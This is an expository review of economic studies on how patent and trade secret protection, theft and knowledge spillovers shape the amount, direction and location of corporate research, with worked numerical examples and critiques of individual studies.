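Economists therefore look for reforms prompted by events outside the country. Lerner used two international agreements, the Paris Convention of 1883 and the 1993 agreement on trade-related intellectual property known as TRIPS. In the years around and after these agreements, 90% of policy changes strengthened protection, compared with 57% at other times. His main results held when he used only the variation in policy linked to these agreements. But the method can't fully separate the effects of the reforms from those of other unusual conditions in the 1880s and 1990s.

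Japan's reform also came largely from outside pressure, which makes it less likely that Japanese companies' research plans caused it. But countries pressured into a reform they don't want may pass the law and then fail to enforce it, in which case a study would underestimate the effect of enforced protection.

### The direction of invention

Patent law can change which inventions people work on without changing how many they make. Moser (2003) studied this in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, using the catalogues of the 1851 Crystal Palace exhibition in London and the 1876 Centennial Exhibition in Philadelphia. National committees chose exhibits for their novelty and usefulness, whether or not they were patented, so the catalogues cover even countries that had no patents.

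Switzerland had no patent law in 1851, but it sent 110 exhibits per million people, second only to Belgium in Moser's comparison. Denmark, which had only rudimentary protection, sent 37 per million, the median. Across both exhibitions, countries' patent lengths were almost uncorrelated with their exhibits per person.

Countries with and without patents differed in the kinds of inventions they exhibited. Scientific instruments, a category that includes watches, made up 27% of Swiss exhibits and 23% of Danish ones in 1851, but only 8% of British ones. Machinery made up a smaller share of exhibits from countries without patents. Moser argues that instrument makers could rely on secrecy, while machine builders needed patents. One group of Swiss watchmakers who shared a secret mechanism agreed to take no apprentices and kept to the agreement from 1823 to 1840. The British exhibits also support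 her explanation, since fewer than 10% of the instruments had patents, compared with nearly 39% of the manufacturing machinery. NBER's *Determinants of Creativity and Innovation*, a later summary of her research, gives 20% for machinery, which is still well above the share for instruments.

However, the Swiss may have specialized in watches for other reasons, and that specialization would have reduced their need for a patent law. The Netherlands is a better test because it abolished patents in 1869 for political reasons. The share of Dutch exhibits in food processing, another industry where secrecy worked well, rose from 11% in 1851 to about 36% in 1876. One Dutch margarine maker kept its improved recipe secret so well that its rival still hadn't worked it out in 1905.

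Some of that rise would have happened anyway. Moser estimates that in countries with patents, food's share of exhibits rose by 12 points, from about 4% in 1851 to nearly 16% in 1876. The Dutch share rose by 25 points, and the end of patents might explain the difference of about 13 points. In 1851, food made up a slightly smaller share of exhibits in countries without patents than in other countries, which doesn't fit her theory. The evidence on food therefore comes mainly from the 1876 exhibition and may depend heavily on the Netherlands.

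Moser's finding on the number of inventions is also uncertain. Her data include thousands of exhibits but only 22 country-level observations, and all the countries without patents were small. Because they had no patents, these countries could also copy foreign inventions freely, which may have made up for weaker incentives at home. Swiss and Dutch copying was similar to East Germany's use of stolen designs, except that it was legal.

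Patent law affected the amount of invention in nineteenth-century Germany, according to Donges and Selgert (2021). German states had different patent laws before 1877, and regions that adopted Prussia's law later sent significantly more exhibits to world's fairs. But Donges and Selgert attribute the increase to more competition and a freer spread of knowledge, not to larger rewards for inventors.

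If theft similarly affects the direction of research, companies would shift towards products that are harder to steal or copy, perhaps without changing their total research spending.

### Where protection raised research

The clearest cases of stronger protection leading to more research involve products that are expensive to develop and cheap to copy. Jacob Moscona's *Flowers of Invention* (2021) studies plant breeding in the US, where new plant varieties became eligible for ordinary patents in 1985. Some crops, such as hybrid corn, already had natural protection because replanted seed gives a poorer harvest, so farmers buy new seed every year. Other crops are hard to hybridize because of their flower structure, and farmers could save their seed. After 1985, companies invested more in the crops that are hard to hybridize and developed more new varieties, and yields rose.

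A similar incentive affects cancer research. Drug companies usually file patents before they begin clinical trials, so a long trial uses up years of protection. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found that companies invest less in preventing cancer and treating it early than in treating late-stage cancer. Trials of prevention and early treatment must run for many years to show that patients live longer. One explanation for the lower investment is that these trials leave little patent life. Another is that executives are too impatient for long projects of any kind, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

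TRIPS provided a broader test, because it required members of the World Trade Organization to offer 20-year patents on drugs, with later deadlines for poorer countries. *Investments in Pharmaceuticals Before and After TRIPS* (Kyle and McGahan, 2011) counted the first human trials of new drugs for 84 categories of disease from 1990 to 2006, and used deaths from each disease as a rough measure of its market. In rich countries with patents, 10% more deaths were associated with about 3.4% more trials. In poorer countries, introducing patents brought no clear increase in research on diseases such as malaria that mainly affect the poor. Patients there often can't pay enough to cover the cost of developing a drug, even if its maker has a monopoly.

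Kyle and McGahan conclude that patents encourage research in rich countries, but their evidence is limited. Most rich countries already had drug patents in 1990, so few changed their laws during the study period. The estimate therefore depends heavily on comparing diseases that kill many people in rich countries with diseases that kill few. Companies would research the first group more even if patents made no difference.

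Plant breeders and drug companies sell products that rivals or customers can copy cheaply, and a single patent often protects most of the value. They also had customers who could pay. Many of the Japanese manufacturers had advantages, such as factories and experience, that a competitor couldn't get by copying a design, so broader patents may have added little for them.

Studies of market size also provide estimates of how research responds to expected revenue. Kyle and McGahan cite two such studies. Ward and Dranove (1995) associated a 10% rise in demand for a type of drug with 5% to 8% more research spending, and Acemoglu and Linn (2004) found that a 1% larger market led to 4% more new drugs. If companies respond in the same way to a loss, theft that cut expected revenue by 10% would reduce research spending by 5% to 8% on the first estimate, and new drugs by about 34% on the second. The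 model with b = 0.5 gives a 19% cut in research, which is between these figures. But the two estimates measure different outcomes, and both come from an industry that is unusually dependent on patents.

### When weaker patents raised research

Patents can also discourage research by companies that fear being sued. Until 2006, a patent owner who won a lawsuit in the US could usually get an injunction to stop sales of the infringing product. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *eBay v. MercExchange* that courts should not grant injunctions automatically. Suppose a phone earns $100 million and infringes a patent on a component that adds $1 million to its value. The phone's maker might pay tens of millions of dollars to settle if the patent owner can stop all sales, but the owner has to settle for much less if a court is likely to award only damages.

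Filippo Mezzanotti's *Roadblock to Innovation* (2021) finds that innovation rose more after the ruling at companies that had been more exposed to patent lawsuits. He attributes this to higher expected returns on research and to easier financing, since companies had less reason to fear a costly lawsuit.

A company can both own patents and infringe those of others, so weaker patent protection can leave it better off overall. But a company whose design is stolen gains no new freedom to use its competitors' technology, so Mezzanotti's finding gives no reason to expect that more theft would increase research.

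## Where multinationals place research when legal protection is weak

Multinationals can do their research where patent and trade secret laws are strong. Yet by the end of 2002, foreign companies had opened more than 400 research centers in China, where enforcement was weak. In the summer of 2002, Minyuan Zhao interviewed researchers and managers at major foreign laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, and those doing advanced research did not seem very worried about theft. In *Conducting R&D in Countries With Weak Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, Zhao (2006) argues that companies sent these laboratories work whose results were useful mainly when combined with knowledge held elsewhere in the company.

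### Research that is of little use to a thief

Intel's laboratory in China wrote software that starts up a computer and works only on Intel chips. Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing developed a program that edits home videos automatically, which Microsoft built into Windows. Researchers told Zhao that outsiders lacked the expertise to copy such work and would gain little from it. One said they "count on the technologies to protect themselves." Once a project was close to becoming a product, the company might watch it more closely or move it to another country.

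Zhao argues that where inventions are easy to copy, local companies earn little from research and so pay researchers little. A foreign company that can protect its results without relying on local law can hire good engineers at those wages, which makes it attractive to do research there.

Suppose an American company is developing a chip and its driver software, worth $100 million together. The company loses $30 million if a competitor copies only the chip design, $10 million if it copies only the driver, and all $100 million if it copies both. Each part has a 10% chance of being copied if it is developed at home and a 40% chance if it is developed abroad. Developing each part costs $20 million at home and $10 million abroad, and splitting the work between two countries adds $3 million. The table applies Zhao's model to these figures, in millions of dollars.

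| Where the work is done | Expected loss from copying | Cost of research | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at home | 4.6 | 40 | 55.4 |
| Both abroad | 25.6 | 20 | 54.4 |
| Chip at home, driver abroad | 9.4 | 33 | 57.6 |
| Driver at home, chip abroad | 15.4 | 33 | 51.6 |

The company does best by sending only the driver abroad. Its expected loss is then $3 million on the chip (10% of 30), $4 million on the driver (40% of 10) and $2.4 million on the combination, because the chance that both leak is only 4%. Sending only the chip abroad is the worst of the four choices, although it saves the same amount in wages.

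This calculation assumes that the two leaks are independent, which is reasonable if the danger is an engineer leaving for a competitor. It is less reasonable if the danger is hackers, because the laboratories Zhao visited shared a computer network with the company's other sites. If half of the leaks abroad also exposed the chip design, the expected loss from the split would rise from $9.4 million to about $26 million, and the company should keep both parts at home.

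### Evidence from patent citations

*Doing R&D in Countries with Weak IPR Protection* (Zhao, 2004), an earlier version of the study, examined whether companies generally divide research this way. It covered 227,034 US patents that 1,567 American companies applied for between 1993 and 2001. Zhao assigned a patent to countries with weak protection if more than half of its inventors lived in them. Her list of 34 such countries includes China and India, but also Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and Spain. The 34 countries accounted for only 1.2% of the patents, though their share rose from 0.6% in 1993 to 1.8% in 2000.

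She then calculated what share of the later patents citing each invention belonged to the same company as the invention. A high share of these self-citations suggests that the company is itself building on the invention.

Among the 227 companies with inventions from countries with weak protection, the self-citation share was about 7% lower for those inventions than for inventions made in the US. For inventions from other foreign countries, it was about 25% lower, probably because distance makes it harder for colleagues to use each other's work. The share was therefore about 23% higher for inventions from countries with weak protection than for those from other foreign countries, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 41%.

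This fits Zhao's explanation, but copying could produce the same result. Suppose ten later patents cite an invention, and two of them belong to the company that made it, so the self-citation share is 20%. If two of the eight outsiders had instead copied the invention without patenting anything in the US, the share would be two out of eight, or 25%. Copying would make the invention look better protected. Companies may also give new laboratories in poorer countries supporting tasks simply because the staff there are less experienced.

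Zhao's comparison between companies is less convincing. Companies with at least one invention from a country with weak protection had self-citation shares about 48% higher than other companies, or 35% higher after she adjusted for their number of patents. But these companies averaged 750 patents, compared with 138 for the whole sample. A company with more patents has more of its own work to cite and is more likely to have at least one team of inventors in China or India. In this comparison, self-citation shares were also no longer clearly higher for inventions from countries with weak protection than for other foreign inventions.

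### Dividing work between sites

Companies also seem to connect their sites more closely when competitors are nearby, even where the law is the same. Alcácer and Zhao (2012), in *Local R&D Strategies and Multilocation Firms*, studied 16 leading semiconductor companies, including Intel, Samsung and Toshiba. They mapped where inventors lived and counted each company's direct competitors in each area.

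In the quarter of areas with the most direct competitors, an invention received an average of 1.72 self-citations, compared with 0.52 in the quarter with the fewest. Total citations did not clearly differ, so the inventions were probably of similar quality. Companies near direct competitors also used multi-site teams more often, especially teams that included inventors from the company's main research site, which means that an engineer who leaves for a nearby competitor takes only part of the team's knowledge.

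Nearby universities and other nonprofit researchers had little effect on self-citation. They would probably have increased it if companies were instead connecting their sites to spread what they learn from neighbors, because companies can learn from nonprofits too. Alcácer and Zhao also note that companies cited competitors less, relative to other companies, inside their own area than outside it. That is weaker evidence, because an area such as Silicon Valley may contain many other companies to cite.

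Quan and Chesbrough (2010), in *Hierarchical Segmentation of R&D Process and Intellectual Property Protection*, used a small survey and three case studies to examine a similar division of work in China. They found that companies could protect their research by dividing it into levels between a center and peripheral laboratories. This is easier in information technology, where many products are modular. A team that writes one module needs to know how it connects to the others but not how they work. A company developing a new alloy may not be able to divide the problem so cleanly.

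Such studies show that companies use this method and believe it works, but three cases can't show how many leaks it prevents. Companies in China also had other ways to protect themselves. In interviews reported in the National Academies' *Protecting and Capitalizing on Intellectual Property and the Types of Research Conducted*, research managers often described ties to local authorities as very important.

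### What changes when protection improves

If the foreign country in the chip example enforced its laws well enough to cut the chance of a leak to 10%, and wages stayed the same, the company could do all the work there and earn $75.4 million. But if Zhao is right about why wages are low, they should rise as local companies start to compete for engineers. If wages reached the American level, the company would earn $55.4 million in either country and have no reason to move.

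Companies seem to send more technology to countries that strengthen their patent protection. Lee Branstetter, Raymond Fisman and C. Fritz Foley studied American multinationals around patent reforms in 16 countries between 1982 and 1999 (*Do Stronger Intellectual Property Rights Increase International Technology Transfer?*, 2006). The royalties that foreign affiliates paid for their parent companies' technology rose after the reforms, and by more than 30% where the parent had relied heavily on US patents beforehand and so had the most to gain.

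Royalties depend on the price of technology as well as the amount transferred. A parent could charge its affiliate more for the same design once a patent keeps local competitors from copying it. But affiliates also spent more on their own research after the reforms, which a higher price for existing technology wouldn't explain.

Japanese companies follow a similar pattern. *Intellectual Property Rights Protection and the Location of Research and Development Activities* (Belderbos, Fukao and Kwon, 2006) used survey data on Japanese multinationals' research at home and abroad. The companies spent more on both research and development in countries with stronger protection, according to a summary by SSTI, an American organization that promotes technology-based growth. This doesn't contradict Zhao, since a company can keep a laboratory in a country with weak protection and still do less there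 than it would under better laws. But countries that protect inventions well also tend to have better universities and richer customers, so it is easy to mistake the effect of these advantages for that of the law when comparing countries.

Stronger protection matters less for products that soon become obsolete. If a local competitor needs three years to copy a product after a foreign company starts making it in the country, the copy arrives too late to compete with a product that sells for only two years, but competes for seven years with one that sells for ten. L. Kamran Bilir (2014) tested this on American multinationals in *Patent Laws, Product Life-Cycle Lengths, and Multinational Activity*, using patent citations to estimate how quickly each industry's technology goes out of date. Stronger patent laws attracted more of the multinationals' activity in industries with long product lives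 than in those with short ones.

Kao and Tadepalli found that espionage victims lost the most revenue in industries that do little research, which fits the same reasoning. But a short product life protects a company only from slow copying. A thief who takes the finished design before the product goes on sale may need far less than three years to copy it.

### Technology as the price of market access

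Some governments have required foreign companies to share technology with a local partner in return for market access. Unlike theft, this is a trade the company can refuse. If a company would make $40 million in profit in the country but later lose $25 million in profit elsewhere to the partner, it gains $15 million by agreeing. It may accept even a bad deal if it expects a competitor to share similar technology anyway.

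Thomas Holmes, Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott (2015), in *Quid Pro Quo*, used a model of the world economy to estimate the effects of China's policy. They used Chinese patents to guide their assumptions about the deals, and concluded that the policy had significantly affected innovation and welfare worldwide. A company that expects to give away part of its technology has less reason to develop it, just as it does when it expects theft. The estimated size of the effect depends on assumptions about how much technology the partners receive and how well they can use it.

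Joint ventures also make it harder to divide research in the way Zhao describes, because the local partner owns part of the laboratory. Zhao notes that China long required foreign companies to have local shareholders, which made it almost impossible to integrate their research there closely with research elsewhere. Nearly all the laboratories she studied opened after China lifted its restrictions on wholly owned subsidiaries. The growth of foreign research in China may therefore be due as much to the looser ownership rules as to a new way of protecting secrets.

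### Foreign buyers of American companies

A multinational may also invest in a country to learn from the companies there, and stronger protection could then deter it. Kandilov and Leblebicioğlu (2020), in *Trade Secrets Protection and Foreign Investment*, studied 9,371 foreign acquisitions of American manufacturers between 1985 and 2015. After a state adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the number of acquisitions there fell by about 20% and their total value by about 50%.

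The buyer of a company legally acquires its secrets, so the Act doesn't stop the buyer from learning them. Kandilov and Leblebicioğlu suggest that buyers also hoped to pick up information from the target's suppliers and competitors. Acquisitions fell only in industries that depend heavily on intellectual property or advanced technology. Buyers from countries with fewer patents, less research and fewer graduates had more to learn, and their acquisitions fell more.

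Kandilov and Leblebicioğlu describe reverse engineering as misappropriation under the Act, but it is legal, so they may overestimate how much learning the Act prevents. The number of deals may also have fallen because owners whose secrets became safer had less need to sell to a larger company. The fall in the deals' value is less certain than the fall in their number, because the data give a price for only 5,141 of them.

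Some buyers may also have chosen targets in other states instead, in which case the comparison between states would exaggerate the fall.

A buyer far from its target might value legal protection more than a buyer in the same city, because it can't easily watch the staff who know the secrets. *Safeguarding secrets, shaping acquisitions* (Arroyabe, Grimpe and Hussinger, 2025) examines the role of distance between the two companies under the same Act.

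### Less research, or research somewhere else

Companies can do more research in total by dividing it between countries. Suppose the chip and driver were together worth only $44 million, and everything else in the example stayed the same. Developing both at home would roughly break even, so any extra cost would rule the project out. Developing the driver abroad, in a country with weak protection but cheap engineers, would earn the company almost $4 million. Local companies in that country may still do less research than they would under better laws, and Zhao's data can't be used to measure that loss because they cover American companies.

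Multinationals have recently made opposite decisions about research in China. In March 2025, AstraZeneca announced a $2.5 billion investment in Beijing over five years, including a new research center. That July, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon was closing its AI laboratory in Shanghai. Export controls, political tension and the size of the Chinese market all affect such decisions, so neither one shows how a company responds to the risk of theft. Kao and Tadepalli's 2026 study, which offers more direct evidence, found that espionage victims did not visibly move their work out of China.

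Economists need to look at research spending across a whole company to tell whether the total has changed or the work has only moved. Suppose a company spends $80 million on research at home and $20 million in a foreign laboratory, then raises the foreign budget to $30 million after that country strengthens its laws. A study of the laboratory alone would find a 50% increase. If the home budget stays at $80 million, total research spending has grown by 10%, but if it falls to $70 million, the research has only moved. The US government's surveys of multinationals record research spending by parents and affiliates separately, so economists can make this comparison for American companies.

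Economists would also need to count researchers, because a reform that raises engineers' pay by 20% could raise spending by as much without adding any research. They still couldn't tell from budgets and staff numbers whether the company had changed which parts of a project each site works on. For that, they would need internal project records, including proposals that managers rejected because the company had no safe place to do the work.

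## Rivals' research, knowledge spillovers and lost sales

A company's research affects other companies in two opposite ways. They can learn from it without paying, which economists call a knowledge spillover. They can also lose customers to the resulting products, which economists call business stealing, although it is legal. A better battery may help a maker of electric bikes and hurt another battery company. A stolen secret likewise helps the thief and hurts the inventor, and the harm is greatest when the two sell to the same customers.

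The effects of learning from competitors' research and losing sales to them are hard to separate because competitors often use similar technology. If a company's value stays the same when its competitors do more research, their research may have no effect on it, or the gains from learning and the losses in sales may cancel out. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the effects by measuring how similar companies' technology is and, separately, how similar their products are.

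### Two measures of closeness

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, set out both formulas in an update of the study. For technology, they sort each company's patents into the patent office's 426 classes. The closeness of companies i and j is

Σ(Tᵢ × Tⱼ) / [√Σ(Tᵢ²) × √Σ(Tⱼ²)],

where T is the share of a company's patents in a class and Σ adds up over all classes. The result is 1 if the two companies spread their patents in the same way and 0 if they have no class in common. For products, the formula is the same, with shares of sales in each industry instead of shares of patents.

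Suppose there are three companies, with sales in millions of dollars.

| Company | Battery patents | Motor patents | Compressed-air patents | Power tool sales | Garden equipment sales | Bike sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill maker | 40 | 30 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Bike maker | 30 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Air-tool maker | 0 | 7 | 24 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Patent counts give the same result as shares because each company's size cancels out. The drill maker and the bike maker have a technology closeness of (40×30 + 30×40)/(50×50), or 0.96, but a product closeness of 0. The drill maker and the air-tool maker have a technology closeness of (30×7)/(50×25), or 0.17, but a product closeness of (80×50)/(100×50), or 0.80.

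The next step is to add up other companies' accumulated research, weighted by closeness in technology or in products. If the bike maker has accumulated $500 million of research and the air-tool maker $200 million, the drill maker's technology pool is about $514 million (0.96 × 500 + 0.17 × 200). Its product pool is $160 million (0.80 × 200). Another $100 million of research by the bike maker would raise the technology pool by 19% and leave the product pool unchanged. The same amount from the air-tool maker would raise the technology pool by 3% and the product pool by 50%.

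Economists can distinguish knowledge spillovers from lost sales only if the two pools often move separately. In the update, the correlation between the pools is 0.43, which leaves plenty of independent variation.

The technology measure treats patents in different classes as unrelated, even if one covers batteries and the other battery chargers. Lucking and colleagues also tried a version that treats two classes as close if the same companies tend to patent in both, and the estimated effects on market value were roughly 60% larger. Neither version can classify a company that keeps all its inventions secret, because such a company has no patents.

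### Effects on value, patents, productivity and research

Bloom and colleagues studied 705 listed US companies up to 2001. The update covers 1,985 companies up to 2015, although its patent data end in 2006. The table shows both sets of estimates as the effect of a 10% larger pool. Effects marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Technology pool, original | Technology pool, update | Product pool, original | Product pool, update |
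|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value, relative to fixed capital | +3.7% | +3.1% | −0.8% | −0.8% |
| Patents, weighted by citations | +4.1% | +2.7% | +0.4% (n.s.) | −0.8% |
| Productivity | +1.8% | +2.3% | 0.0% (n.s.) | −0.1% (n.s.) |
| Research, relative to sales | +1.0% (n.s.) | +1.2% | +0.8% | +0.5% |

The original estimates imply that, in the example, the bike maker's extra $100 million would raise the drill maker's value by about 7%, while the air-tool maker's extra $100 million would lower it by about 2%. A real pool contains hundreds of companies, so one company's budget would barely change it.

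Companies also do slightly more research when their competitors do. The text of the update gives the effects on research as 12.5% and 5.4%, but its coefficients imply effects only about a tenth as large. The response to competitors grew from nothing detectable in the late 1980s to about 0.8% more research for a 10% larger pool of competitors' research after 2010. This gives some support to the idea that a stronger competitor spurs research, but the estimates don't cover a thief that becomes a stronger competitor without doing more research.

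Lost sales also vary by industry. According to Lucking and colleagues, the original study found that the effects of competition were larger in pharmaceuticals than in computer hardware or medical devices, probably because drug companies often develop close variants of each other's products.

A boom could produce some of these results without learning. If demand for batteries surges, battery companies become more valuable and do more research. Both studies therefore used tax credits, which make research cheaper in some states than in others for reasons that should have little to do with battery demand. In the update, this method reduced the estimated effect of the technology pool on market value by two-thirds and left it only marginally significant. The effect of the product pool did not change, nor did the finding that companies become more productive when others research similar technology.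 The lost sales therefore seem real, while the effect of learning on market value is less certain.

### Private and social returns

The private return is what a company gains from an extra dollar of research, and the social return is what all companies gain together. At the typical company in the update, each dollar of accumulated research goes with $2.345 of annual sales. Multiplying this by the estimated effects shows what an extra dollar of research does in a year:

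- It raises the company's own output by 3.5 cents (2.345 × 0.015).
- It takes 10.1 cents of sales from competitors (2.345 × 0.043).
- It raises output at companies with similar technology by 54.2 cents (2.345 × 0.231).

The private return to a company's R&D is 13.6%, counting both its own extra output and the sales it takes from competitors. The social return is 57.7%, and it excludes those sales because competitors lose what the company gains. About three-quarters of the private return comes from sales taken from competitors.

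That share depends on a guess by Lucking and colleagues that half of what competitors lose is lost output and half is lower prices. The private return would be 23.7% if the loss were all lost output and 3.5% if it were all lower prices. The calculation also treats all companies as equally large and equally connected, but Bloom and colleagues found that research by smaller companies has lower social returns, because these companies work in technological niches where fewer others can use the results.

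The original study put the private return at 20.7% and the social return at 55.0%. A draft of the update, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen's *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, suggested that the gap had widened. The published version found both returns broadly stable from 1985 to 2015. It attributed the lower private return to a smaller estimate of how much a company's research adds to its own output.

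The published update finds that the social return to research is about four times the private return. It also misstates this result as $4 of social benefit for each dollar of research.

### Licenses that look like free learning

Companies often pay for each other's technology through licenses, patent sales and joint ventures. If the bike maker's research earns it $20 million and helps the drill maker earn another $40 million, and the drill maker pays a $30 million license fee, then the bike maker gains $50 million and only $10 million of the benefit is free. An economist who doesn't see the fee would get the same $60 million total, but would put the bike maker's gain at $20 million and the free learning at $40 million.

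In *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D* (2022), Arqué-Castells and Spulber estimated the effects of free learning and paid technology transfers together. They used data they had collected on technology deals between listed North American companies from 1990 to 2014, described in *Widgets and wodgets* (2018). They found that the usual method substantially understates the private return to R&D and overstates the gap between private and social returns. Gains from trading technology account for about 10% of the companies' revenue, according to the University of Groningen's summary of the study, also titled *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D* (2022).

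Lucking and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that if a license fee equaled the full benefit, the buyer's market value would not rise, so any rise must reflect something the buyer didn't pay for. That is a good defense of their market value estimates. But they calculated the social return from productivity, which they measured using sales, and a company's sales don't fall when it pays a license fee. The social return may still be right, since a fee only moves money between companies, but the gap of four to one is probably too large.

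Theft can also cost an inventor licensing income, because a company that steals a design has no reason to pay for a license. The inventor can lose this income even if the thief never sells to the inventor's customers.

### Spillovers under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act

Trade secret law aims to stop misappropriation, but it may also reduce what companies legally learn from each other's research. Wang's *Trade Secrets Laws and Technology Spillovers* tested this with 4,156 listed US companies between 1980 and 2015. It divided the research each company could learn from into research by companies based in states that had adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act and research by companies based in other states.

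Companies learned less from other companies' research if it was done in states with the Act. A 10% larger pool of such research was associated with about 0.6% more patents if it came from states without the Act and 0.4% more if it came from states with it. Wang estimates the reduction in spillovers at 27% based on patents and 51% based on companies' research spending. Fewer inventors also moved to a company from others with similar technology if those others were in states with the Act, which suggests that hiring was one way knowledge spread.

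The difference may be larger than 27%. The average pool from states with the Act was $5.7 billion, compared with $3.3 billion from the others, so a 10% increase meant many more dollars of research in the states with the Act. Based on these averages, a dollar of research from those states produced roughly 57% fewer additional patents at other companies than a dollar from the other states.

However, the Act may not be the cause. New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts were among the states that adopted it late or never, and their companies' research may be unusually useful to others regardless of the law. The estimates for patents generally held when Wang compared each company with itself over time, but similar results for profits and market value disappeared. Wang also assigned all of a company's research to the state of its headquarters, which Png did not do.

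The data may also contain a mistake. In a worked example for 1999, Wang names four states without the Act but leaves out Massachusetts, which didn't have it either and was home to eight of the 47 companies in the example. This could be an error only in the text, but if it affects the whole data set, the study misclassifies one of the country's main centers of research.

Taken at face value, a 27% reduction in spillovers would remove about 15 of the 54.2 cents that other companies gain from each dollar of research. Research would then have to grow by about a third to restore the total benefit, but Png found increases of only about 3% in the industries that responded to the Act. This calculation is rough because it applies the return on an extra dollar to all research and assumes the Act caused the whole difference.

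A reduction that large would be surprising if the Act had stopped only theft, because most learning between companies is legal. The Act could also have made employers wary of hiring from one another, and the shift from patents to secrecy would have left other companies with fewer published inventions to learn from. Wang did not measure how similar the companies' products were, so his results can't show whether the companies that learned less were the inventors' competitors. Inventors gain from keeping their work from competitors, but they gain little from keeping it from companies in other markets, which could have used it.

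### The cost of a leak depends on who gets it

Suppose the drill maker earns $50 million from a new battery. If the bike maker steals the design, the drill maker keeps all its customers and loses only the $5 million it could have charged for a license. If the air-tool maker steals the design and launches a cordless drill, it might take $20 million of the drill maker's profit. The share of earnings lost, d in the model from the first section, is 0.1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. With a 20% chance of theft and b = 0.5, the drill maker would cut research by 4% if it feared only the bike maker and by 15% if it feared only the air-tool maker.

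*Knowledge Flow and Sequential Innovation* (Belenzon, 2006) shows that spillovers can raise an inventor's returns if others improve on the invention and the inventor then learns from their improvements. If the inventor never learns from them, it only loses. A thief has good reason to keep its improvements secret, so the inventor is less likely to learn from them than from improvements by those who learned of the invention openly.

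Estimates of ordinary business stealing probably understate the harm a direct competitor can do with a stolen secret. In the original study, a company would lose only about 6% of its value if its competitors doubled their accumulated research. The espionage victims studied by Kao and Tadepalli lost 24% of their revenue on average. Value and revenue are different measures, but theft can be expected to do more harm because it lets a competitor make the victim's product, while the competitor's own research would usually lead to a somewhat different one.

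The victim's loss still differs from society's loss. If the air-tool maker earns $12 million from the stolen battery and its customers save $10 million through lower prices, others gain $22 million while the drill maker loses $20 million. If the thief were foreign, a government that counts only its own country's companies and consumers could count the full $20 million as a loss. In Kao and Tadepalli's study, the victims' lost sales don't seem to have gone to the competitors in the comparison group.

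Society can lose much more when companies forgo research. If the drill maker cuts a $100 million research budget by 15% for fear of the air-tool maker, it gives up about $2 million a year and society loses about $8.7 million, based on the returns in the update. Most of society's loss falls on companies such as the bike maker, which would have learned from the research and may never know it was canceled.

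## What secrecy costs inside research organizations

Secrecy may keep research from colleagues as well as competitors. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld results from publication before World War II because they feared that Nazi Germany would use them to build an atomic bomb. The physicists could still discuss the results among themselves. Szilard later worked on the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb, and objected to its rules against sharing information between colleagues.

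Companies use compartmentalization, which limits employees to the information their own tasks require, because employees are often the ones who leak. According to strategy+business' *Listen Do You Want to Know a Secret*, a 2010 review of almost 400 federal trade secret lawsuits found that the wrongdoer was an employee or business partner in more than 85% of them. These lawsuits probably overrepresent insiders.

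### How restrictions slow research

In *Keeping Organizational Secrets*, Liebeskind (1997) divides companies' methods of keeping secrets into structural isolation, rules and compensation schemes. She concludes that secrets are difficult and costly to keep.

Structural isolation means separating people, for example by confining them to one part of a building or forbidding them to talk to certain colleagues. It can lead teams to repeat each other's work. If five teams each run the same $200,000 test of a coating because they can't share the result, the company pays $1 million instead of $200,000. Isolation also keeps a chemist from hearing about problems on other teams that she could have solved.

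Rules on handling documents take up researchers' time. Retention pay, such as shares that employees forfeit if they leave, costs money that could have gone to research. A company that pays 500 employees an extra $40,000 a year to stay spends $20 million, enough to hire 100 more researchers at $200,000 each. It may also miss ideas that new employees would have brought from elsewhere.

These costs arise whether or not anyone tries to steal the research. In the model from the first section, a company with a 22% chance of a theft that would reduce its earnings by 20% expects to lose 4.4% of its earnings. Even if compartmentalization eliminated theft, it would be worthwhile only if it reduced research productivity by less than 4.4%.

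### Delays at HP Labs

Some research organizations accept the risk of leaks. *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018) is a case study of HP Labs, the research arm of Hewlett-Packard. The director said the lab had decided to keep as much information as possible open to employees so that groups could pick up ideas from one another.

The lab was stricter with customers' information and commercial plans, and it kept some government material on computers with no network connection. It guarded technical results less closely, partly because few other organizations had the equipment to use them.

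The researchers expected employees to say that secrecy hurt creativity or led to bad decisions, but employees complained more often about delays. In one software project, the lab put identifying tags in each copy of the source code so it could trace a leak. The tags worked, but they delayed distribution of the code and lengthened the project. In another project, a partner's country required encrypted messages, while HP's auditing rules favored unencrypted ones, and reconciling the two took extra work.

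Delay shortens a company's lead over competitors, which is one of the main benefits of secrecy. Suppose a company could launch a product today and expects a rival to launch a similar one in 24 months. If security rules delay the launch by two months and the rival's plans don't change, the company loses about 8% of its time alone in the market.

The study is based on interviews with only five of the more than 60 people at one site. Employees may also mention delays more often than duplicated work because delays are easier to notice. A researcher knows when she is waiting for a file, but she doesn't know when a colleague she isn't allowed to talk to has already solved her problem.

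Organizations can also be less secretive than their written rules suggest. One HP engineer said he would tell a colleague something he wasn't supposed to share if it would prevent a serious mistake, but he would not do the same for an outsider.

### Legal protection and sharing within companies

If companies restrict internal access to information because they fear leaks, stronger legal protection should lead them to share more of it internally. Andreicovici, Bormann and Hombach (2025) tested this in *Trade Secret Protection and the Integration of Information Within Firms* by measuring the share of a company's sites connected to its enterprise management system, the software it uses to run its business.

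States adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act at different times. Using these differences, one study found that companies connected more of their sites after adoption. The effect was stronger at companies with more to lose from revealing information and weaker at companies that gained more from coordination, perhaps because the latter would have connected their sites anyway. Connecting more sites also improved the quality of companies' internal information and decisions.

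This suggests that stronger trade secret law could make research more productive as well as safer. Better internal communication could explain part of the small rise in research spending that Png found after the Act. But enterprise systems mostly hold information such as orders, inventories and accounts, so a laboratory can be connected to one without its scientists sharing more results with other laboratories.

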